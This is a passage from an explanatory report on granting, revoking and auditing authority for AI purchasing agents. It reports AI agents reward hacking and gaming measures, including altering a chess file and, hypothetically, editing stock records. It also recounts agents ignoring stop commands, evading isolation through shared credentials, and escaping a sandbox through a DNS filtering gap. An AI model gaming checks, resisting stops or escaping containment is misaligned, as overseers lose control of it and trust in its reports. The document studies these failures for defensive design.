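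### Tasks as broad as a role

A manager who is tired of writing task grants may write one as broad as "handle purchasing for the third quarter". It names a piece of work and has an end date, but it needs nearly every permission a purchasing agent could hold. It therefore works like a grant to a named agent, with the same excess permissions and the same disruption if someone revokes it.

Payment mandates can move in this direction too. AP2 allows a mandate to recur within a total budget, for example once a month for up to twelve payments, which suits a printer-ink subscription. But a mandate may also recur "on demand", and the limit on the number of payments is optional. An on-demand mandate with no such limit, a long list of payees and a distant expiry date would work much like a company card.

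Under Noyan's weights, the role limits of the six departments ranged from 16 points for legal staff to 26 for engineering and security, while an average task was left with fewer than five. A firm could score its own permissions in the same way and flag any task that would get, say, more than half of its role's total. Some large tasks will justify that much access, but most can probably be split at a point where a person would want to check the work anyway, such as between choosing the furniture and paying for it.

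### Authority drift

Authority drift is the gradual widening of authority as a task passes from one agent or tool to the next. Surapani and colleagues say it is likely to occur in sub-agents, because sub-agents may have their own memories and credentials. In a well-designed system, each step can only keep or narrow the authority it received.

The drift often happens without anyone deciding to pass on more. Suppose the assistant asks a sub-agent to arrange a delivery date with the branch manager. The sub-agent calls a calendar tool, and the tool logs in with an administrator's account that can read every calendar in the firm. The assistant never had access to the finance director's diary, but its sub-agent now does. To prevent this, the tool has to check each request against the whole chain as well as its own login:

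effective authority = user's authority ∩ task grant ∩ sub-agent's share ∩ tool's access

The symbol ∩ means that every item on the list must allow the act. This works for kinds of act but not for amounts. Sub-agents that share a budget, like Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents, need either separate portions of it or one running total.

Tools can apply the formula only if the request includes information about the task, which many current credentials lack. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) criticised A2A, a widely used protocol for communication between agents, for overbroad permissions and poor control over token lifetimes, and proposed short-lived tokens with narrower scope. Two Internet-Drafts, which are working documents and not adopted standards, go further. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would put the task and the chain of delegation into the token, though that draft expired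 in August. IETF's *AAP* (2026), a July draft, proposes a short-lived token for the grant and a separate one for each delegation between agents.

Until tools can read such tokens, the firm can put a small program between the sub-agent and the calendar. The program would hold the administrator's login, accept only requests for the branch manager's free times during the furniture job, and return only those times.

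## Authorising an outcome and leaving the means open

A task grant works best when someone can tell in advance roughly which steps the work will need. Those steps are hard to predict when the work is keeping the purchasing firm's warehouse stocked with packing material. The purchasing assistant may need to order early before a holiday, change suppliers during a strike or accept a thicker box when the usual one runs out. It can also check stock and delivery times every hour, while the head of procurement might read a report once a month. Both are reasons to grant the outcome and let the assistant choose the means.

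### Mission command

Armies have a well-developed practice of this kind, which the US Army calls mission command. A commander gives subordinates an order that states the result and its purpose, and they decide how to achieve it. US Army doctrine from 2012 gives the aim as "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". The commander's intent is a short statement of why the operation is taking place and what the situation should be when it ends. If a unit finds that the bridge it planned to use is gone, it can work out from the intent whether a different crossing would do.

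The reasons for this practice are much the same as the firm's. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to the doctrine, explains that subordinates often understand a battle better than their superiors do, and that nobody can foresee every blocked route or supply shortage.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) requires subordinates to keep their initiative within the law of war, other applicable law and the rules of engagement, so some acts remain forbidden even if they would serve their commander's intent. Likewise, the firm's ban on changing suppliers' bank details should still apply under the warehouse grant.

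Mission command also depends on people who know each other's habits. Later U.S. Army doctrine names seven principles, including competence, trust and shared understanding. Even with common training, the practice is hard to sustain. General Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", and that for some, practice differed considerably from doctrine.

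It is less certain whether AI agents can follow an intent in this sense. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article by a former commander of airmen at Fort Meade, reports that they can, though the writer had to learn by trial and error how to convey intent to them. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often agents misread an intent. A firm can reduce the risk of a misreading by stating the purpose along with the target. "Keep ten days' supply of boxes, so that no customer's order ships late" gives an agent some basis for deciding what to do when boxes are unavailable but padded bags would work.

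### How much discretion to give

Economists have a standard model of this choice, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. The principal wants the decision to equal θ (theta), a number that only the holder knows and that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder wants θ + b, where b is the holder's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wants, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The principal can't pay the holder to behave differently and can only choose which decisions to allow.

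Suppose θ is the amount of packing material the firm would order if it knew next month's demand, on a scale where 1 fills the warehouse. The assistant can predict demand perfectly but prefers to order 0.1 more than θ, perhaps because its instructions emphasise never running out.

If the firm gives the assistant no discretion, the best it can do is to order one half every month, with an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. If it gives full discretion, every order is 0.1 too large, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.0100. The firm can also let the assistant order any amount up to a cap, c. The assistant then orders exactly c whenever it would prefer more, which happens in months when θ is above c − b. The best cap equals the average of θ in those months:

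c = (c − b + 1) ÷ 2, so c = 1 − b

With b = 0.1, the cap is 0.9. The assistant orders b too much whenever θ is below 1 − 2b, and the capped months add ⅔b³ to the expected loss:

expected loss = b²(1 − 2b) + ⅔b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

This comes to 0.0087. The same formulas give the losses for larger biases:

| Bias b | No discretion | Full discretion | Freedom up to 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
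| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, discretion brings most of the benefit and the cap adds a little. At a bias of 0.3, full discretion is worse than none, but discretion with a cap is better than either. At 0.5, the assistant would always order the capped amount, so the firm might as well set the order quantity itself.

The cap is also easy to audit, a benefit not included in the losses. An auditor can check whether an order was below 0.9 just by reading it, whereas checking whether it was the right size requires knowing θ, which the firm didn't know when it delegated the decision. But in months when θ is above 0.9, both the firm and the assistant would prefer a larger order than the cap allows. Letting the assistant ask for more in those months would help.

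Holmström proved that a cap is the best rule in this simple case, as Ball and Gao (2024) recount in *Benefiting from Bias*. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the bias vary with θ. They found that a continuous range of permitted decisions was still best unless the bias was very sensitive to θ, in which case the principal should allow only two decisions. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave general conditions under which such a range is best, and showed that these conditions hold when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

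*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that when a grant covers two decisions, it can be better to fix their sum and leave the split to the holder. If the firm had two warehouses, it could set the total order and let the assistant divide it. If the assistant tends to order too much for both warehouses, the fixed total prevents that while still letting it use its information about each.

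The holder may also have to work to find out θ. Ball and Gao show that, if the bias is small, the principal should forbid a range of decisions around the one the holder would make without learning θ. In the warehouse, this would mean banning the usual monthly quantity. An assistant that hadn't counted the stock would then have to order an amount that was probably wrong. With software, it is simpler to require a recent stock count before any order goes out.

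### When the bias is unknown

The firm can calculate the best cap only if it knows the assistant's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that assuming such knowledge is unrealistic for AI systems. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a much worse possibility, in which the AI's goal may be either to help its user or to do harm, and asks how to contain the damage by limiting both the AI's information and its discretion.

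*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supposes that the principal doesn't know how often each value of θ occurs, and judges each rule by its worst-case loss. If b is at most one half, no fixed rule has a lower worst-case loss than full discretion. A cap can reduce the average loss, but the worst-case loss stays at b².

Choosing the limits at random does better than fixing them. In their example, b is one half and the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. The principal can reduce this loss to 0.1875 by fixing the decision at 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise letting the holder choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The best random rule always permits one low default, forbids the decisions just above it, and usually permits a higher range whose limits vary.

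Randomising helps little when the bias is small. With b = 0.1, their formula gives a worst-case loss only about 0.01% below that of full discretion, too little to justify having to explain a random limit to an auditor. The same rule remains best if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias. This result is more useful to the firm, which could compare some of the assistant's past orders with actual demand and plan for the largest bias it finds plausible. That would cover an assistant that orders somewhat too much, but not one that pursues an entirely different goal.

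### Measured and unmeasured results

A principal who authorises an outcome needs some measure of success, and the measure rarely covers everything the principal cares about. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a principal who can see that an agent has placed forty orders but can't see the reasoning behind them. The agent may also have relied on a vendor's web page that the principal never saw and would have rejected. Giving the agent more freedom reduces the work of monitoring it but increases what economists call residual loss, the harm from decisions the principal wouldn't have made.

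Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a strong incentive on one measure can make the overall result worse. Their agent divides limited attention among several activities, so paying more for one draws attention away from the others, including any the principal can't measure. Holmström and Milgrom mention the argument that teachers paid by test scores will neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and they also mention workers paid by the piece who produce more at the expense of quality. A fixed wage can be the best contract in such cases, even when the principal has good measures of some of the work.

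An AI agent earns no wage, but its training rewards and the targets in its instructions can have a similar effect. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI. In their version, an agent gives each quality of its work a weight:

- for a measured quality, λr + (1 − λ)w
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true value to the principal, r is the reward for it, and λ is how much the agent's behaviour depends on the measure rather than the principal's real aim. Suppose the firm values low prices and reliable suppliers equally but measures only prices. If w = 1 for both qualities, r = 1 for prices and 0 for reliability, and λ = 0.5, then prices get a weight of 1 and reliability 0.5. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into prices and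 20 percent into reliability, although the firm would want an even split.

Wang and Huang conclude that this distortion is inevitable for any optimised agent. They also argue that it grows as agents get more tools, because the possible interactions between tools multiply faster than anyone can evaluate them. Both conclusions follow quite directly from the assumptions, and the size of the effect depends on λ. In the example, the total value of the work falls by only about 5 percent, but it would fall much further if λ were 0.9.

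Holmström and Milgrom's theory also suggests restricting what the agent may do when the result is hard to measure, since a limit on competing activities can replace an incentive. They predict that firms will let a salesperson on commission do more personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because commissions already direct the salesperson's attention to the job. An outcome grant therefore needs tighter limits on the means when success is poorly measured. Another remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The firm could give one agent a price target for standard boxes and leave the choice of new suppliers to a buyer or another agent with no such target.

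### Agents that meet the target the wrong way

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a goal without achieving what its author intended. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term reward hacking for cases in which an agent exploits the reward or the measurement itself. It cites several reports from 2025. The evaluation group METR found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Palisade Research tested OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 at chess, and in some runs the model tried to win by altering the file that recorded the position.

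The benchmark gives agents work that involves several steps and tools, and compares closely related models to see the effect of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that this training raised the rate of exploits on the benchmark from 0.6 percent to 13.9 percent. *SpecBench* also describes Terminal Wrench, a collection of 331 tasks that agents can cheat on and 3,632 records of agents doing so.

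If the firm's agents pursued 200 outcomes a month, a jump in the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 percent would mean about 28 exploits instead of one. But researchers design these tests to contain shortcuts, so the rates can't predict how often the purchasing assistant would cheat. The firm's systems may have fewer shortcuts, or some that nobody has thought to test.

Testing a model on one kind of shortcut doesn't show whether it will cheat in other settings either. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games, covering four types of exploit, and ran each model five times in each game. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined honest wins with little cheating. Yet a model's behaviour in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another, even for exploits of the same type. Five runs per game are too few to measure any single rate well, but the differences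 between settings are a good reason to test an agent on the firm's own measures.

For the warehouse, an obvious measure is the number of days on which the stock record shows enough boxes. An assistant with permission to edit that record could meet the target without buying anything. It could also order cheap, plentiful boxes that are too weak to use. Removing the permission prevents the false entries, but preventing the bad orders requires a better measure, such as the number of customers' orders that leave on time and arrive undamaged.

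### Proofs that a program can check

The case for granting an outcome is much better in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a Lean version of the proof, which dates from the day after the models found it.

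Nobody could have listed the steps of the proof in advance, since that list would have been the proof. Checking the result is easy, and the method of finding it matters very little. An agent that tries a thousand bad ideas on an isolated computer wastes computing time but harms nobody. Stopping it leaves no half-finished orders, and anyone can run the check again years later. Tomašev and colleagues would delegate this kind of work most readily.

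Specification gaming remains possible even here. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement expresses the intended conjecture and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. The outcome must also be the only thing the principal wants. Wang and Huang's distortion disappears when quality has a single dimension, as it does if the aim is just a correct proof. A mathematician who also wants to understand why the theorem is true cares about a second dimension, which Lean doesn't measure.

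The warehouse lacks most of these advantages. Staff can count the boxes, but the assistant may have signed a poor contract or alienated a good supplier to get them, and the firm may not discover the loss for months. Revoking the grant would stop further orders but would not undo those acts. An auditor would also struggle to tell whether an act was within the grant, because almost any purchase could plausibly serve the goal of a full warehouse. The explicit limits on spending, suppliers and contracts are much easier to check.

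### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers want to rule out the widest grants of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up control. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints.

Their scale has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which tools to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, which steps to take and when to stop. Up to this point, developers decide which functions exist, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the fifth level, the agent can create functions that nobody provided, and developers can no longer foresee all the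 ways it might breach security.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. This is good evidence for independent checks but weaker evidence that human control is enough, since people were also in charge of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. People can correct a machine only if they have time and another source of evidence.

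Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of highly autonomous systems hope these systems could compensate for human error, help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and bring large economic gains. They reply that people should keep some control even over such systems, and that they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. Their analysis does find that increasing autonomy can improve assistance and, when systems are accurate, efficiency. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the last step, to an agent without fixed constraints, adds enough benefit to justify its risks. Their review of products and earlier research doesn't measure that added benefit or those risks.

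The delegation model gives a more precise argument for wide discretion. When the assistant's bias is 0.1, the firm's loss is more than eight times as large under a fixed order as when the assistant chooses. But the firm does better with a cap on the assistant's choices whenever the assistant has any bias, so the model supports wide discretion only within limits.

An outcome grant can meet much of Mitchell and colleagues' objection if its limits are outside the agent's control. An agent that writes code to search for a proof on an isolated computer may choose almost any method but still works within predefined constraints. Giving the same freedom to a purchasing assistant with a web browser and a company card is more dangerous, because the assistant could write its own program for placing orders. Before leaving the means open, the firm should find out whether the spending limit would still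 hold if the assistant tried to get round it.

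## Making revocation work

Suppose the purchasing assistant is arranging to move desks to the new branch office. It has reserved a van with a haulage company, and its message confirming the booking is waiting in a queue, which a booking program on a different server works through in order. The branch manager then calls off the move. An operator cancels the task, revokes the assistant's token and ends its process, and all three steps succeed. Ten minutes later, the booking program reaches the message and confirms the van.

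*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to distinguish cancellation from revocation. Cancellation is a request for software to stop, while revocation is complete only when no further act can take effect under the grant. Revocation was incomplete in this case because an act could still take effect.

### What a stop signal proves

Each of the operator's signals was accurate, but none of them covered the queue:

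| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The task's software received the request or tried to carry it out | Other programs continue work they have already accepted |
| Token revoked | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Tokens derived from it still work, as do requests that services accepted earlier |
| Process ended | One program has stopped running | Queued messages, timers and remote programs carry on |
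| One service reports no open work | Nothing is pending at that service | A message already on its way arrives afterwards |

Cancellation is weak partly by design. In both the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and A2A, a cancellation is only a request to stop, because remote work may already be impossible to stop.

The software that runs agents can also fail to stop their actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, using no AI model, only small programs that recorded when an act took effect. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate worker thread could complete its act after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Khan also tried tools that Python could interrupt in three of these frameworks, and cancellation worked in all three. The sixth framework, in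 JavaScript, failed even with interruptible tools.

Approval pauses had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can wait for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, if the agent started a second action in the same step, that action went ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. Live models triggered this failure in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks they tended to make changes one at a time, so the failure is probably rarer in everyday use.

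A stop order sent to the agent itself is weaker still. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, and ignored her repeated commands to stop, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had to switch off her computer, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Khan's remedy is to route every act through a separate program before it takes effect. The program blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it can't block an act that reaches the outside world by another route.

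### Zhu and Wang's protocol

Zhu and Wang extend this idea from one framework to all the services that a grant reaches. Their protocol has five main steps:

1. **Retire the grant.** A permanent record marks the current version of the grant as retired. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or widen authority under that version.
2. **Find the dependent work.** The software lists everything that relies on the retired version, such as sub-agents, tokens, timers, reservations and queued messages.
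3. **Place the barriers.** Each service that can still act, such as the haulage company's booking system, starts refusing requests that rely on the retired version.
4. **Account for work in transit.** Every message between services has its own identifier. The software must match each one sent with a record that its destination accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. **Report the result.** The answer is stopped, not stopped or unknown.

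The first and third steps can't happen everywhere at once, so the haulage company's system may accept a booking after the firm retires the grant but before the company's barrier is in place. The protocol counts that booking as real. The company's system issues a receipt showing that it accepted the booking before the barrier was in place, and the final report is incomplete without that receipt.

The fourth step catches messages in transit, which separate checks of each server would miss. The assistant's server may report an empty outbox just after sending a booking message, and the booking server may report an empty inbox just before receiving it. Both reports are correct even though the booking is still on its way. Matching individual message identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

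The software reports "not stopped" if it has a record of any live work under the old grant. If it has no such record but is missing information from some service, it reports "unknown", however long it has waited. If a haulage company's system offers no barrier and no way to check a booking, the result will therefore always be "unknown", and someone at the firm will have to phone the haulage company.

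### A worker with two grants

The booking program may also arrange paper deliveries under the firm's grant for office supplies. Shutting it down would halt those deliveries, but leaving it running would let it confirm the van under the retired furniture grant.

Zhu and Wang handle this by recording, for each piece of work, every combination of grants that would authorise it and which combination it is using. When the firm retires a grant, work that relies on it may continue only by switching to another sufficient combination. The switch happens in one recorded step, which repeats the authorisation check and can't enlarge the job. If the van was also going to carry paper, and the office-supplies grant would cover the whole hire, the booking can continue under that grant. If each grant covered only part of the cost, the hire needed both, so losing either one ends it.

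Faulty information can spread through shared work too. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, ran a smart-home service in which a planning agent had put an error into a schedule. An assistant read the schedule and sent commands to a lamp, while a separate automation agent ran two other devices without using it. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. On average over five runs, the controls gave these results:

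| Control | Faulty lamp commands that got through | Sound automation commands kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 of 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 of 10 |
| Block every device command | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Trace who had used the schedule and stop only them | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Tracing reduced collateral stoppage for the automation agent from 100 percent to zero. Airlock could halt the assistant completely or withdraw only its permission to control the lamp, but with the second option the assistant kept giving users answers based on the bad schedule. Airlock also has to be told which output is faulty, and the agents' messages and commands must pass through its software.

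### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang wrote 17 scenarios for their protocol, specified the right result for each in advance, and got that result in all 17. The most informative scenarios tested the same late act under different controls. The act went through in both runs with cancellation alone, and in the only run where the software retired the grant without placing a barrier. When the software did both, the barrier blocked the act in each of two runs. It also blocked the act after a restart, and when a program that had started before the revocation tried again. This is good evidence that adding the barrier stopped the act.

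A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the records of test runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the revocation, and recalculated the checksums so that the files looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

Zhu and Wang chose the cases in their small test suite and ran them all against local stand-ins for outside services. The results show that the software follows its design in those cases, but not how often it would fail across a dozen companies' systems. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped", provided that its list of services is complete and every act passes a barrier. The report could be wrong if, for example, the purchasing firm forgot to list email as another way to book with the haulage company. Even a correct report doesn't undo earlier bookings.

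### Expiry, token revocation and cascades

Few firms will build all of this for a purchasing assistant, but cheaper methods can achieve part of the same result. The simplest is to issue credentials that expire quickly and renew them while the grant lasts. If a token lasts an hour and the firm stops renewing it, the token and any copies expire within the hour, or after 30 minutes on average if the decision comes at a random moment. The drawback is that agents doing legitimate work also depend on the renewal service. With five-minute tokens, a ten-minute outage of that service stops every agent.

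*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a variant that suits chains of sub-agents. Its "heartbeat-bound" credentials work only while the parent agent regularly proves that it is still running, so stopping the parent also disables its sub-agents within a known maximum time.

Revoking a token can end access sooner than waiting for it to expire, but only at services that check with the issuer each time. A service that stores an earlier approval may keep accepting the token. Neither method would have stopped the van, because the booking program had already accepted the job and didn't need the assistant's token again.

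Cascading revocation, which comes from database research, deals with permissions that holders have passed on. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, designed it for System R, an IBM database in which users could share their tables and let others share them further. If Ann gives Ben a permission, Ben passes it to Cal, and Ann then revokes it, both Ben and Cal lose it. The permissions end up as they would have been if Ann had never made the grant.

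Revocation is harder when a user holds the same permission from two sources. Griffiths and Wade solve this with timestamps. Suppose that at time 20 Ann gives Ben permission to delete records. Ben passes it to Cal at time 25, Dee gives Ben the same permission at time 30, and Ann revokes her grant at time 35. Ben keeps the permission because Dee also granted it, but Cal loses it because Ben had it only from Ann when he passed it on. If Dee had made her grant at time 15, Cal would have kept the permission too. The timestamps also prevent two users from keeping a revoked permission alive by granting it to each other.

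If Ann doesn't want Cal's access to depend on what Dee did, she can label her grant, and Ben can pass it on under the same label. When she revokes it, everything granted under that label is revoked too, whatever other permissions Ben holds. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added the opposite option, a revocation that doesn't cascade. A firm might want this when a manager leaves but the grants they issued are still sound.

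These methods need a record of who granted what to whom. *VERA* (2026) points out that ordinary certificate revocation doesn't supply one, because it cancels a credential rather than one link in a chain of delegation. Cascades also remove only permissions, so the queued van booking would remain. In System R, if a running transaction had already gained access to a table, a revocation took effect on that table only when the transaction ended. A database transaction usually ends in moments, but an agent's task can last for weeks, so the purchasing firm should check the grant before each payment.

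### What to shut for each unit

To revoke a grant to a named agent, the firm has to find every running copy, its sub-agents and their credentials, and then whatever starts new copies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents in an internal security evaluation used shared credentials for a software repository to create a message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Zhan and colleagues recount that after the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days. The firm also has to notify suppliers who rely on the agent.

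Revoking a task requires finding everything that belongs to it, including its payment mandate, reservations, queued messages and each sub-agent's share of the work. This is manageable if every item has the task's identifier from the start. The usual problem is a tool that logs in under its own account and drops the identifier, as the calendar tool with an administrator's login might. Programs that serve several tasks should keep running and refuse requests only from the cancelled one.

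To revoke an action class, the firm closes the checkpoint that every act of that kind passes through, for instance by telling the card issuer to decline payments for office supplies. It doesn't need to find the holders, but it does have to know the other routes to the same effect, such as a supplier that invoices monthly instead of charging the card. The checkpoint must also test each act when it takes effect, or a payment that someone approved yesterday will still go out today.

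Outcomes are the hardest to revoke because nobody listed the acts beforehand. To keep the warehouse stocked, the assistant may have set up recurring orders, begun negotiations and written a script that reorders boxes every Friday. If the target stays in its instructions or saved notes, the assistant may also resume the work with permissions it holds for something else. The firm can make this activity easier to find by giving each outcome its own account and budget from the start. Closing the account then stops most of what the assistant started, but someone still has to look for contracts and remove the target from the instructions and notes.

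If the firm withdraws only an operating condition, it should measure how long the last agent takes to leave that condition after the revocation, as with California's emergency zones.

### A stop that took two and a half hours

On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI reached the public internet from a sandbox that was meant to be closed off. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces the escape to a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The agent used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

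OpenAI's monitoring worked quickly. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) reports, based on the company's own account, that the system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first question got through. An employee confirmed seeing it three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

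The agent therefore had access for about 162 minutes, including the 12 it took to detect the problem. Perfect monitoring would have saved only those 12 minutes, while a working automatic stop could have saved most of the other 150. In response, OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, and it paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. A pause this broad is easier to justify when an automatic stop has just failed, because other runs may rely on the same mechanism.

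A firm can test its stop by rehearsing it. Once a quarter, staff could start a harmless task with a queued message and a sub-agent, revoke the grant halfway through, and time how long it takes until the last service stops acting on it. Two days before the incident, California's governor similarly ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier AI models and to check regularly that it works.

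### Putting a price on delay

A simple formula gives the cost of a slow revocation:

exposure = acts per minute × minutes until effective × loss per act

Suppose a fault makes the purchasing assistant place two bad orders a minute, and each loses the firm $30 on average. Every minute of delay then costs $60:

| Method | Minutes until effective | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process by hand, as slowly as in OpenAI's case | 150 | $9,000 |
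| Letting a one-hour token expire, at worst | 60 | $3,600 |
| Letting a five-minute token expire, at worst | 5 | $300 |
| A barrier at the payment service | 0.1 | $6 |

These figures count from the moment the firm decides to revoke, so taking 15 minutes to notice the fault adds $900 to every row. Queued work needs its own entry, because forty bad orders in a queue that nobody has shut will cost another $1,200, however soon the token expires.

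The average can also hide a rare large loss. If 99 orders lose $10 each and one loses $2,000, the average loss is about $30. The five-minute token allows ten orders. Together they would usually lose $100, but about one time in ten they would lose more than $2,000. A cap on each order limits such a loss better than a faster stop does.

The firm can also use the formula to set the assistant's speed limit. If the firm uses one-hour tokens and can tolerate a loss of $600, the assistant may place at most 600 ÷ (60 × 30) orders a minute, which is 20 an hour.

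The formula leaves out the cost of stopping sound work, which sometimes makes the narrower method better. Suppose that disabling the whole account takes one minute and delays sound orders at a cost of $500, while finding and blocking the one supplier at fault takes 20 minutes. If the fault costs $60 a minute, disabling the account costs $560 in total and blocking the supplier costs $1,200. If the fault costs $6 a minute, the totals are $506 and $120, so the firm should take the time to find the supplier. A temporary hold can combine the two methods. Airlock's more selective mode first holds everything that might carry the fault to a protected device, then releases the holds that turn out to be unnecessary. Because a hold is reversible, the firm can impose one on weaker evidence than it would want for a permanent revocation.

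### Half-finished work

A car that can't continue its trip needs a safe place to stop, and so does a purchase. The right state depends on how far the order had got:

| Where the order was | How to leave it |
|---|---|
| Drafted | Save the draft, but block its submission |
| In the firm's queue | Remove it and record the removal |
| Reserved with the supplier | Release the reservation, or let it lapse if that costs nothing |
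| Sent, with no reply | Treat it as possibly bought, and ask the supplier |
| Confirmed | Leave it in force until someone decides whether to keep it |

Revocation is most awkward when an order has received no reply. Revoking the grant blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend continuing to count the item against the task's limit until the service confirms what happened. Otherwise, whoever takes over the job may buy it again.

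Conventional software guards against duplicates by giving every attempt at an operation the same identifier, so that the supplier can recognise a repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that agents can defeat this. After a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, split the order or switch tools, and the new request no longer matches the old one. The firm should therefore block all new orders for the same item until someone has resolved the first order.

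Cleaning up also requires authority, which the assistant has just lost. It can no longer cancel the van, return the desks or even ask the haulage company about the booking. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work with its own authorisation. The firm could authorise a buyer or a second agent in advance to query, cancel and return orders, but not to place them.

Undoing every reversible action isn't always safe. If half the desks are already out on the street, cancelling the moving van leaves them there, so someone who knows how the move is going should decide whether to cancel.

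## Making audit work

A month after the branch manager called off the move, the haulage company sends the purchasing firm an invoice for the van. The finance department has to find out whether the booking was within the furniture grant and who is responsible for it. That depends on what the grant covered, when the firm ended it and when the haulage company accepted the booking, so an auditor needs records of all three.

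### A different question for each unit

What an auditor has to ask depends on what the grant attaches to:

| Unit | The auditor's question | What records can settle | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Was this the authorised agent? | Its account, model version and credential | Whether a change that the grant doesn't mention made it a different agent |
| Task | Did the act serve the task? | Whether the act has the task's identifier and came before the expiry | Whether the task needed it |
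| Action class | Did the act fall in a permitted class and meet its conditions? | Amount, payee, product code and time | Whether an unusual item belongs in the class |
| Outcome | Did the agent reach the result? | Stock counts and delivery dates | Whether the means were acceptable |

Suppose the assistant pays an approved supplier $480 for four desk lamps. If the firm granted authority to the assistant as an agent, the auditor only needs to check the account, version and spending limit. If the firm authorized the purchase through a rule for small orders, the auditor only needs the price, supplier and product code. If the firm assigned the task of furnishing the branch office, the delivery address is some evidence that the purchase was authorized, but someone who knows the office has to judge whether it needed the lamps.

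With an outcome grant, reaching the result and staying within the grant are separate matters. An assistant told to get the office ready by Monday may succeed but buy lamps that nobody wanted, or it may miss the deadline without breaking any limits. The auditor should first check the assistant's actions against the explicit limits, then let whoever set the goal judge the rest.

### Setting the test before reading the records

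Professional auditors agree on their criteria before they examine the evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this practice to statements about AI agents. An auditor can't check the statement "Our agent is safe" because it omits four things that any auditable statement must specify: the policy and its version, the acts and period the statement covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

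In Zhao's example, which uses invented records, a firm states that a person approves every external email its document agent sends. Zhao narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March 2026, and to a policy that a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the file beforehand. The auditor compares the agent's own log with logs from the authorisation server, which issues permissions, and the mail gateway, which every external email passes through.

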